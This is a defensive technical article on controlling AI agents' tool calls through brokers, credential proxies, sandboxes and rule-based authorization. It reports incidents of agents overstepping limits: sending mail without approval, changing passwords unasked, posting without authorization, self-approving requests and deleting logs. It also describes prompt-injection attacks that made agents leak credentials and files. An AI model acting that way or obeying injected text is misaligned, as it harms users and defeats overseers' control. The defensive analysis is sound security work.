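# Separating an AI agent's tool calls from their approval, and keeping critical configuration changes out of ordinary sessions

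## Tool calls, authorization and approval

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The model only produces text. To pay an invoice or edit a setting, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an operation and gives its arguments. Another program reads the request and performs the operation. Because the model and the program that acts are separate, a designer can put a check between them. A broker is a program that does this by deciding whether to allow each tool call and carrying out those it allows. Some designs also prevent the agent from making any critical configuration changes in an ordinary session, meaning a conversation or run in which it does everyday work and may read text from strangers. Critical configuration changes are changes to where money, data or messages go, to credentials such as passwords,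 or to the limits on the agent itself.

An agent makes tool calls in a loop. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then writes either a reply or a tool call. For a tool call, the software runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The user's instruction and a stranger's email returned by a tool therefore reach the model in the same form, as text in one long input. But nothing happens outside the model until the software runs a function. *Agentao* (2026) applies this in a runtime for building agents into other software. The model may propose an action, and the runtime determines whether it runs, how, and under what constraints. The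 runtime also gives each proposal a stable identifier that links the permission decision, the tool's output and the record for later replay.

### Four steps from proposal to effect

For example, a clerk in a company's accounts department asks an AI assistant to work through the morning's email. One message, apparently from a regular supplier, says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The assistant proposes to update the supplier's record.

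The proposal is the tool call, here a request to set a supplier's bank details to a given account number. It is only text and changes nothing by itself. Authorization is the broker's decision, under rules the model cannot change, that the call may run. The broker might check whether this clerk may edit supplier records and whether this kind of session allows the edit. Approval is a decision by a person, or by someone or something acting for them, to let one specific operation run. Here a finance manager might call the supplier on a number already on file, then accept or refuse the change. Execution is the write to the accounts database, which the broker performs with a credential the model cannot access.

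Authorization and approval are easy to confuse because both end in a yes or a no. If the rules bar all changes to bank details from a chat, a manager's approval makes no difference. If the rules allow such a change with a manager's approval, the broker needs that approval, among other facts, before it can authorize the call. Most calls, such as opening an invoice, need authorization but not approval.

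Products often merge these steps. The simplest agent software runs whatever call the model writes, so proposing a call also authorizes it. Other products show the user a box marked "Allow" and run whatever the user accepts, without checking the call against any rule. In a third arrangement, the user tells the model to ask before acting, and only the model enforces that instruction.

Meta's tests of a personal agent show what can go wrong in that third arrangement. The agent, known inside the company as Hatch, works in a person's own email, calendar and payment accounts. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* reported on the testing shortly before launch. According to a summary of that report, Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), Hatch changed the password on an employee's health-tracking account by itself and sent an email that its user had told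 it to clear first. A person familiar with the work said that these incidents predate the current safety layer, in which a hard gate pauses the agent for the user's approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. This evidence is second-hand, comes from one company and does not include a failure rate. In the email case, though, the approval requirement existed only as words in the model's input, and the model went ahead without approval, whereas a gate in code does not depend on the model's compliance.

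Because the steps are separate, prompting a call is not enough to authorize it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) builds a checker, SARA, on this distinction. The email may give the assistant a good reason to propose the update, but its sender has no authority to permit edits to the company's records. SARA instead looks for support in the user's request and the record of calls that have already run. It rejects an unsupported call before the call has any external effect and tells the agent why, so the agent can plan again.

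### Three kinds of wrong proposal

The proposal to update the supplier's record can be wrong in three ways. The first is prompt injection, where text the agent reads steers it as if it were an instruction, such as an email written by a fraudster. The second is overreach, where the agent does more than the user asked. In this case the email is genuine, but the clerk asked only for a summary of the inbox. The third is an honest mistake, where the email is genuine and the clerk did ask for the update, but the model swaps two digits or opens the record of another supplier with a similar name.

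In the first two cases the tool call can be identical to a correct one, so a broker that examines only the call cannot tell them apart. It also needs the user's request and the source of the account number. *ToolFence* (2026) supplies both to a judging model, which compares each call with the user's authenticated request and denies it if it is uncertain. The system can label each argument according to whether its value came from the user, the output of a named tool, or the model. In the supplier case the label would trace the account number to the tool that reads email. This is useful, but the label would be the same whether the email was forged or genuine. Distinguishing the two requires a fact from outside the session, such as the answer to the manager's telephone call.

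All three kinds occurred at Meta within a year. Shopifreaks reports that Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read, a plain case of prompt injection. It also reports that Hatch moved a tester's travel points into a hotel chain's account instead of booking a hotel. That looks like a mistake, though it could also be called overreach. Which it was depends on what the user meant, and users seldom spell that out.

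Overreach continued after Meta launched the agent to the public under the name Muse. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites internal posts that describe made-up purchase information and users receiving chats that seemed meant for other people. The misdirected chats may come from a fault in the surrounding software rather than from the model's judgment.

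In an earlier case, from March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply without authorization. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours employees without clearance could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, but added that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent's only unauthorized act was a forum post, which many rule-writers would class as harmless.

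### The confused deputy

Part of this problem is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. The programmer Norman Hardy used the term in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing service. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The operator had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the output file. The user had no right to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler destroyed the records.

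In Hardy's story, the user supplied a file name, the compiler supplied the permission to write to it, and the system never checked whether that permission was meant to be used with that name. The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it can write to the supplier records but gets the account number from an email sender who cannot. Hardy's remedy was to make permission travel with the name, so that a user who cannot write to a file has no way to designate it for output. Ordinary text carries no such permission, which is one reason agents are prone to this problem.

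Attackers exploited a flaw of this kind at scale in 2026. Meta had given Instagram an AI support assistant that could help people recover their accounts. Attackers asked it to send the recovery message for someone else's account to their own email address, and it did. This worked on accounts without two-factor authentication. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks ran from around 17 April until early June and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hacked accounts included the Obama-era White House account and a senior US Space Force official's.

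Accounts of the cause differ. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* attributes the flaw to the chatbot treating whoever it was talking to as the account's owner. In its breach notice, which Whittaker quotes, Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a separate code path that did not compare the address in the request with the address on file. Meta's account is self-serving, but it puts the missing check in the right place. Attackers can persuade a chatbot, but if the code that sends the link compares the two addresses, the result is the same whatever the attackers say.

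### The reference monitor

A 1972 planning study led by James Anderson for the US Air Force gives the standard description of a check that attackers cannot bypass. It described a reference monitor, which mediates every attempt by a user or program to read, write or run something. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for its builders to analyze and test completely. Later accounts usually list separately a fourth requirement, that nothing can bypass it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned similar ideas into design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing whatever no rule permits. Separation of privilege holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, and the same reasoning supports asking a manager as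 well as a clerk.

A broker is an attempt to build a reference monitor for an agent, so the same requirements apply. "Always invoked" covers calls that the agent makes in the background or through helper agents. "No path around" is hard to meet when the agent has a command line and can contact a website without using the intended tool. Tamper-proofing matters more than it did for Anderson's programs, because some agents can rewrite their own software. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can build its own tools and edit itself. The language model can't be its own monitor, because the mechanism must be small and fully testable, and nobody can test a large model's behavior on every input. This also counts against using a second model as the monitor.

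As described, Meta's design for Muse follows this pattern. Meta designed it on the assumption that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will reach it through the data it reads. According to Sheasha, the agent sees no real credentials, and every interaction with the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. On the day of the launch, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) cited internal posts about an agent that bypassed guardrails and exposed someone's private photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Paul does not specify which guardrails, so the episode does not show that Sentinel failed, but it does show why a claim that an agent has no path around a control needs to be tested.

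Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules it has. In Hardy's story, the operating system checked the write to the billing file and correctly allowed it under its rules, because the compiler had permission. A broker that checks only whether the agent may edit supplier records will likewise allow the fraudster's update.

### Why destinations and credentials differ from other actions

The company can lose more if the broker wrongly passes a new account number for a supplier than if it wrongly passes a single payment, because every later payment to that supplier goes to the attacker until someone notices. A check can't detect the fraud in those payments because it compares them with the supplier's record, which the attacker has changed. The invoice is real, the amount matches, the supplier is known and the right manager has approved.

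Suppose the checks miss a fraction *p* of wrong calls, and each payment is worth *v*. A wrong payment then costs *pv* on average, while a wrong account number costs *pnv*, where *n* is the number of payments made before the error is discovered. With three monthly payments of €20,000, one missed call costs €60,000. Checks on the payments themselves do not reduce this loss, and correcting the record afterwards does not recover the money.

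Credentials extend the damage from one stream of payments to everything an account can do. The Instagram attackers each needed one reset link to take over a whole account, including its direct messages, and any linked accounts. Instagram's systems treated every later login as valid. Hatch took the same type of action when it changed a health-tracking password, although the story involves no attacker. Whoever holds the new password controls the account, and that may not be the owner. A change to the agent's own limits is even worse, because it raises *p* for every call that follows.

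Such changes are also rare. A supplier may change banks once in several years, while payments go out every week. Refusing all critical changes in ordinary sessions therefore interrupts little everyday work, provided the company has another way to make the legitimate ones. Meta took a similar approach when it repaired the Instagram assistant. It disabled the chatbot and removed the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts, so that no request to the assistant could produce a reset, however it was worded.

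## Making the broker the only way to act

A broker may refuse the fraudster's change to the supplier's record, but the assistant can still make the change if it can reach the accounts database another way. Preventing this requires three conditions. The agent must hold no standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that keep working from one task to the next. The broker must hold those credentials and make every allowed call itself. The target system, or the network in front of it, must refuse any request that does not come through the broker.

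An agent that holds a credential can act without asking the broker. Many software keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, and *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) notes that an agent holding such a key can both use it and reveal it. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would not have exposed the attack, because the instruction came from the user, but the agent could not have sent the credentials if it had been unable to read them.

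Some brokers only return a verdict and leave the agent's software to make the call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way by default. If the agent's software ignores a refusal, or sends different arguments from the ones the gateway checked, the gateway cannot stop the call. An optional component solves this by forwarding allowed calls itself and adding the credential only after authorization.

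Kodathala also ran into the third problem, a target that accepts requests from elsewhere. In tests with two agent programs, the gateway was connected, but the programs' own tools for running commands, editing files and using the web were still switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala's remedies are a checker that looks for leftover tools, a network lock on the agent's machine, and a credential store that the agent cannot read. In the accounts office, the database could accept edits to supplier records only from the broker's account.

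*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. More than 40% of the servers exposed tools without authentication. Anyone who knows such a server's address can bypass a broker placed in front of it.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent

A credential vault lets an agent use a key without seeing it. The agent names a connector, which is a stored record of an outside service and its key. A trusted component adds the key after the request leaves the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to that service's address.

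Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that their own company sells. They ran code where the agent's code would run and searched its settings, files and prepared requests for keys. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to two unrelated services, to check whether the vault would attach a key to the wrong request. All 16 probes matched the researchers' predictions. In one, GitHub accepted an authenticated request from code that contained no key, so a dead network connection does not explain why the other probes found no leaked keys. A separate connector failed because its stored settings put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the service rejected the call and no key leaked. The researchers did not test redirects or a hostile destination, and 16 probes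 cannot give a failure rate.

The same researchers scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with more permissions than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, but the difference makes sense because an agent that cannot read a key can still ask the vault to use it.

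The component that adds the key therefore also has to check the request. When Claude Code runs on the web, the agent's environment holds only a narrow credential for a proxy, a program that relays requests. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy inspects each upload of code, for instance to confirm that it goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. In Anthropic's Slack agent, each conversation thread gets an isolated environment without credentials, and the proxy blocks any request that matches no rule, according to Anthropic's *security and data*. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy, but doesn't get the keys behind it. That design's proxy limits how often the agent may call, which destinations it may reach and how much data it may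 send.

Storing every key in one place also makes that place a more attractive target. Kenney and colleagues note that in June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored there. Such a theft does less damage if the keys expire quickly and allow only a few actions.

Dantuluri and Sundi apply this to agents that pass work to helper agents. By default, the main agent often gives helpers its own broad credential. Their broker instead issues each helper a signed token that lists what the helper may do, expires soon and works only for the program it was issued to. A helper that passes work on can narrow the list but not widen it.

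In tests, four threats all succeeded against a default setup and failed against this broker: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking wider permissions, and a compromised helper. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 actions on average under the broker, compared with all 8,100 under a shared credential.

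Much of this follows from the design. A random forgery should never pass a cryptographic signature check, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the simulation. No live model was involved. One attack did work, because an attacker who could impersonate the helper's program could use its stolen token. Their review of existing software is more informative for someone building an agent. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. None has built-in authorization by default, so developers have to add a broker themselves.

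### NVIDIA's reference design

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a design for companies that want all three conditions. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company controls, instead of on the employee's computer. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* lets the agent act only when three independent layers all allow it. The network must permit the destination, the service must accept the credentials, and the rules must allow that type of action on that service. For email, the baseline lets the agent search, read and draft, but a person reviews each message before it is sent. A credential proxy holds the secrets and performs the call.

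The network blocks every destination not on a signed list. Only the staff who run the platform can add one, and neither the user nor the agent can request an addition as an approval during a run. In NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, a "trusted access broker" logs users in and carries all traffic between the virtual machine and the company's internal network. The document requires that no other network route exist, and describes the consequence of breaking that rule as "bypass = bypass-everything".

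NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* divides the work into two phases. The first provides the virtual machines, the closed network, logging and human approval for actions that change something. The second adds the credential proxy and a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can access. A company that stops after the first phase may therefore still have raw keys inside the agent's process. The closed network limits where the agent could send those keys, but this helps only as far as the permitted destinations are safe.

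### Where to intercept a call

A designer can intercept an action at several points between the model and its effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews the options and finds a recurring trade-off. A check closer to the resource has more power to enforce its decision and is harder to bypass, but it has less information about the task and the reason for the call.

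| Place of the check | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The user's request, the conversation and the proposed call | Calls by another route; hidden actions inside a tool |
| Tool proxy | The operation, its arguments and the tool's response | The purpose of the task; side effects inside the tool |
| Network | The destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | Changes to local files; the meaning of a permitted request |
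| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The meaning of an action within an application |
| Target service | The record and the operation | Who or what prompted the call |

A tool proxy is the natural place to enforce a rule about bank details, because it receives both the operation and the account number. It has to check the arguments, not just the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero shuts the program down, and a list of permitted tool names cannot distinguish that call from a routine one.

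A tool proxy can also filter what tools return. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a proxy that does both, using four models and 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow. The study counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents given six written rules about handling data failed in 57.6% of trials, and adding the proxy reduced that to 0.2%. A reviewer model that read only the agent's messages, tested with just one agent model, left the failure rate at 58.6% because the tools had already run by the time it received the messages.

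The proxy reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that loss was intended, since the rules required the proxy to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more. The share of trials in which the agent did the permitted work safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The researchers chose tasks where a rule ought to intervene, so the figures do not measure how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. In four answers across the trials with the full proxy, the agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format, a leak that no filter on single values would stop.

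Network checks are less precise. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to a list of approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for that service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic then added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. Keeping the user's keys away from the agent would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker supplied the key.

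Checks in the operating system catch actions that a tool does not disclose. A tool described as a code checker may check code correctly and also delete a system file. The tool call looks harmless, but deleting the file requires a system call, which is a request from a program to the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls before they take effect. Fixed rules settle the common cases and a language model judges the others. In 340 attacks on coding agents, this supervision reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each harmless task. About one in ten attacks still succeeded, because intercepting an action does not guarantee that it will be judged correctly. Checks in the operating system also cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

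The places where a check can be enforced complement each other, and Surapani and colleagues recommend using several. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of boundary determines which operations a check can inspect and which effects it can block. For a change of bank details, a tool proxy can apply the rule, while the network and the operating system prevent the agent from bypassing the proxy.

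### Names and objects

Even a broker that receives every call can approve the wrong action, because a call identifies its target by name, such as a file name or a supplier's name, and acts on whatever that name refers to when the call runs.

File links are the standard example of how a check on a file's name can miss which file is actually opened. A symbolic link is a folder entry that redirects to another file. Suppose a rule forbids reading `.env`, a file in which programmers often keep passwords, and a folder contains a link called `config.txt` that points to it. If an agent asks to read `config.txt`, a check that only compares names will allow the request, and the operating system will follow the link and return the passwords.

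Following the link before deciding solves only part of the problem, because someone can redirect it after the check but before the file is opened. Security researchers have known about this gap for decades, but agents make it worse because an agent under an attacker's control can create the misleading links. In one disclosed flaw, six coding assistants wrote through such a link to a file outside the project, while their approval windows showed the user the name of the link.

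*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) finds the same gap elsewhere in the work of coding agents. A permitted command may behave differently when the agent adds an option. A project's settings may cause a trusted program to run other code. A harmless-looking file may become dangerous when the programmer's editor later runs it outside the sandbox. The accounts office has a version of this problem if two suppliers have similar names. The broker should find the record the name refers to, base its decision on that record, and write to that same record.

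### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, follows one rule: authorize the object that the operation will use, and use only that object. It assumes an attacker already controls the agent completely, including the model and any code it runs.

The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. It can load the software it needs, read its own signing key and connect to the broker. It cannot open a network connection, start another program or directly read the project files it is working on. Every read and write goes through the broker, so each one is recorded.

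The broker handles a request in six stages:

1. It authenticates the request by checking the signature, the time and a single-use number, so that other programs cannot impersonate the agent or replay an old request.
2. It resolves the request to an object. For a file, it follows all links, confirms that the result lies inside the project folder, and notes the number by which the file system identifies the file.
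3. It decides on that object under the policy.
4. It holds the request for a person if the policy requires approval. The approval, too, applies only to the resolved object.
5. It executes the operation. To read a file, the broker walks to it one folder at a time, refuses any link it meets, and stops if the file it reaches has a different number from the one it checked.
6. It records the result in a signed log.

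These steps cover direct requests, but an agent also needs to run programs. When it asks to run a script, the broker cannot tell from the command which files the script will open. The broker therefore translates its file rules into instructions for a second sandbox and starts the script inside it. The operating system applies the same policy each time the script tries to open a file. The second sandbox is stricter in places. A running script cannot wait for a reviewer, so the sandbox refuses whatever the broker would have held for approval. The script also cannot use the network or start other programs.

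The default policy has 26 rules about files. They protect files likely to contain passwords and files that other tools run later. The policy allows anything in the project folder that no rule mentions. Allowing unmentioned files makes ordinary work easier, but it departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and someone has to add a rule whenever a new tool starts running files of its own.

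### What the tests found

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against a macOS version. After each one, the test checked whether the attacker had succeeded, for example whether a secret had reached an outside service, instead of relying on the broker's reply. The comparison systems were an agent with direct access to its tools, an allowlist of permitted tools and commands, and the same allowlist with a sandbox around each command, modeled on those in commercial products. For harmless work, a simulated reviewer approved every request that reached it.

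| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Harmless operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool access | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist with command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Commey's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

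The fourth row isolates the effect of making the broker the only way to act. It uses the same broker and rules as the full system, but the agent runs as an ordinary program. All ten attacks that avoided the broker succeeded. The agent read secrets directly, opened its own network connections, approved its own pending request by editing the broker's files, and deleted entries from the log.

Commey also removed other defenses one at a time. When the system no longer resolved names to objects, five more attacks succeeded. Removing the file rules in the second sandbox let seven more succeed, so a policy in the broker alone would have left a large gap. When requests that needed approval ran without it, 18 more attacks succeeded, including 13 of the 14 that the full system had held for approval. A reviewer who accepts everything would therefore undo much of the protection.

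The suite included imitations of ten publicly disclosed incidents. The full system blocked seven and held three for review. The allowlist alone failed on all ten, and adding the command sandbox stopped four.

The security measures broke three routine programming workflows: creating an isolated Python environment, building software with a program that starts other programs, and saving changes with a shortcut that the broker does not support. Speed was less of a problem. A request that did no work took 4.0 milliseconds, and a short Python run took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. The harmless operations triggered eight approval requests.

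The tests used one small project and scripted requests, without a commercial agent or a live model, and Commey designed both the system and the attacks. Building the attacks and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in the system, seven of them mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. Commey fixed all eight before the final tests, but reports that extending the suite kept revealing new ways to misname things. The count of two successes applies only to these 74 attacks and doesn't predict how often new attacks would succeed.

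Both successes sent a secret to a permitted address in a disguised form that the broker's scan for known key patterns missed. Each request went through the broker, which resolved the destination correctly and allowed the traffic under its rule. Commey suggests tracking where sensitive data goes after the agent reads it, or never giving one agent both access to secrets and a way to send data out.

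## Deciding by fixed rules what a call may do

A broker that receives every call still has to decide on each one. One way is to write a function with fixed rules. Its inputs are the tool, the arguments, the state of the session, and the policy, meaning the set of rules in force. Its output is one of three outcomes:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

If the outcome is "allow", the broker carries out the call. If it is "deny", the broker refuses and normally tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. If it is "ask", the broker holds the call until a person approves or rejects it. No language model takes part in choosing among these outcomes, and the same inputs always give the same outcome, so a tester can check the function case by case.

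The state covers facts that build up during the work, such as how much the agent has already paid out today. The broker has to collect these facts itself. Before each decision, the system in *LEANGUARD* (2026) reads them from the service that keeps the official record, so a model cannot satisfy a rule by writing that a customer has already approved.

### A payment call and four rules

Suppose the accounts assistant proposes to pay €4,200 to a supplier, Brandt Paper, at an account ending in 7731. The tool is `pay_supplier`, and the office has four rules for it:

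1. Deny the payment if the account is not the one in the company's supplier register.
2. Deny it if it would take the day's total above €50,000.
3. Ask a finance manager if the amount is above €10,000.
4. Allow payments against an open invoice.

The broker looks up Brandt Paper in the register and finds the same account, so rule 1 does not match. The agent has paid €12,000 today, so the new total would be €16,200 and rule 2 does not match either. The amount is too small for rule 3. An open invoice exists, so rule 4 matches and the outcome is allow.

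The broker adds the €4,200 to the day's total before it sends the payment. If the bank's reply never arrives, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that tried again might pay twice. The system in *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also counts each attempt against its limit before the tool runs, and does not restore the allowance if the tool fails.

If the call contains the fraudster's account number, rule 1 matches and the broker refuses it. A €14,000 payment to the correct account is less simple because it matches both rule 3 and rule 4.

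### Precedence and defaults

When two rules match, the outcome depends on which kind the broker checks first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. In that order, the manager has to approve the €14,000 payment. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask, so rule 4 matches before rule 3 and the payment goes out without approval. Docker's documentation mentions this and advises narrowing the allow rule. A company that moved its four rules unchanged from Claude Code to Docker's software could lose its approval step.

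Both products give deny rules precedence, so an administrator can forbid something without rereading every rule that might permit it. Other designs also let later additions tighten the rules but not loosen them. Claude Code customers can attach their own checking code, called a hook. According to Anthropic, a hook can refuse a call, but if it returns "allow", the deny and ask rules still apply. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a feature, still in beta, that lets a project set stricter rules than its group's, but not looser ones.

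A call that no rule matches needs a default. Agenra denies such calls, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. GitLab sorts tools into read, write and delete, and by default it allows read tools and asks about the others. But it always allows a tool that has no rule at any level, which is convenient for a harmless new tool but dangerous for one that moves money. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, however, GitLab gives the agent no tools.

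Agenra's decision function combines these choices. It denies a call that is malformed, exceeds its limit, matches a deny rule, or matches no allow rule. If a call matches an allow rule but one of the rule's requirements is not yet met, the call pauses. The function then denies the call if an argument has the wrong origin or if the earlier steps break a rule, and otherwise allows it. Deny rules take effect before any pause, so nobody has to consider a call that they forbid.

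### Arguments and effects

A tool's name alone does not distinguish the fraudster's payment from the correct one, so Docker's rules can also match arguments. For example, a rule can allow commands that begin with `ls`, which lists files. But matching text controls effects only roughly. A rule against `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, does not block other commands that delete files.

Agenra's rules apply to the effects declared for each tool. A mail tool, for example, is declared to send a message to the address in its `recipient` argument. A permission then covers sending to a particular address, and a message to two recipients uses up two sends. This works only if the declarations are complete. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

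Tool developers can describe what their tools do through the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool carry hints about whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it deals with outside systems. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), software should by default treat a tool without hints as able to change data, destroy it and reach outside systems. Software must also treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious tool can be falsely labelled read-only.

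A language model can also classify tools from their descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this for a broker that applies rules such as "never delete anything" across many services. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and had three people label 120 of them, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. A Claude model read each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and labeled what the tool could do, such as send, spend or delete. Yan used 20 of the human-labeled tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test them.

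On the 100 unseen tools, the model's set of action labels matched the human labels exactly 69.0% of the time, and its main action matched 90.0% of the time. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, matching keywords such as "delete" produced exactly the human labels 43.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. The gain was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Asking the user also leaves the decision to someone who may approve the wrong action, as many did in Yan's user study. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs.

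These error rates come from a deliberately hard sample, so they may overstate the errors on ordinary tools. But Yan did not test tools with deceptive descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. It can still draft labels for a person to correct, starting with those for tools that handle money, messages or credentials. The classifier labels the tool rather than the individual call, so even a perfect label for `pay_supplier` would not show who is about to receive the money.

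### Where an argument came from

Argument provenance is a record of where each value in a call came from. With such a record, the accounts office can require that an account number come from the user or from the supplier register. A number that appears only in an email does not count, however genuine the email looks. Enforcing this takes four steps:

1. The company decides which sources it trusts for each sensitive argument.
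2. The broker labels every value with its source when the value arrives.
3. The broker keeps the labels attached as the agent copies and combines values.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the broker checks the label of each sensitive argument against the rule.

The third step is the hardest because the values pass through a language model, whose output carries no labels. The systems below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

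An action is not authorized just because the content it uses came from a trusted source. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a study of agents on Android phones, distinguishes where content came from, how a call's argument was derived from it, and whether the user authorized the action. For example, an agent could take a report from an approved source and send it to a recipient the user never approved.

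*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) traces an argument to its source by matching values. Its broker records every value that each source has supplied. The broker refuses a call if a protected argument matches only values from untrusted content, but the call can go ahead if the same value also appears in the user's request. The paper's sample rule for sending money protects the recipient argument this way, requires the agent to have checked the balance first, and grants permission for one call within 30 seconds.

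They tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which the tools return planted hostile instructions. The attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o as the agent's model, and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run. Three kinds of attack still worked against GPT-4o on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. Some changed only what the agent wrote in its answer, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

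A rule about state can have side effects in the same system. The system keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. Each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample rule requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal therefore cuts the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can pay anyone. An attacker who provoked one refused call could stop the payments for some time.

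### CaMeL and FIDES

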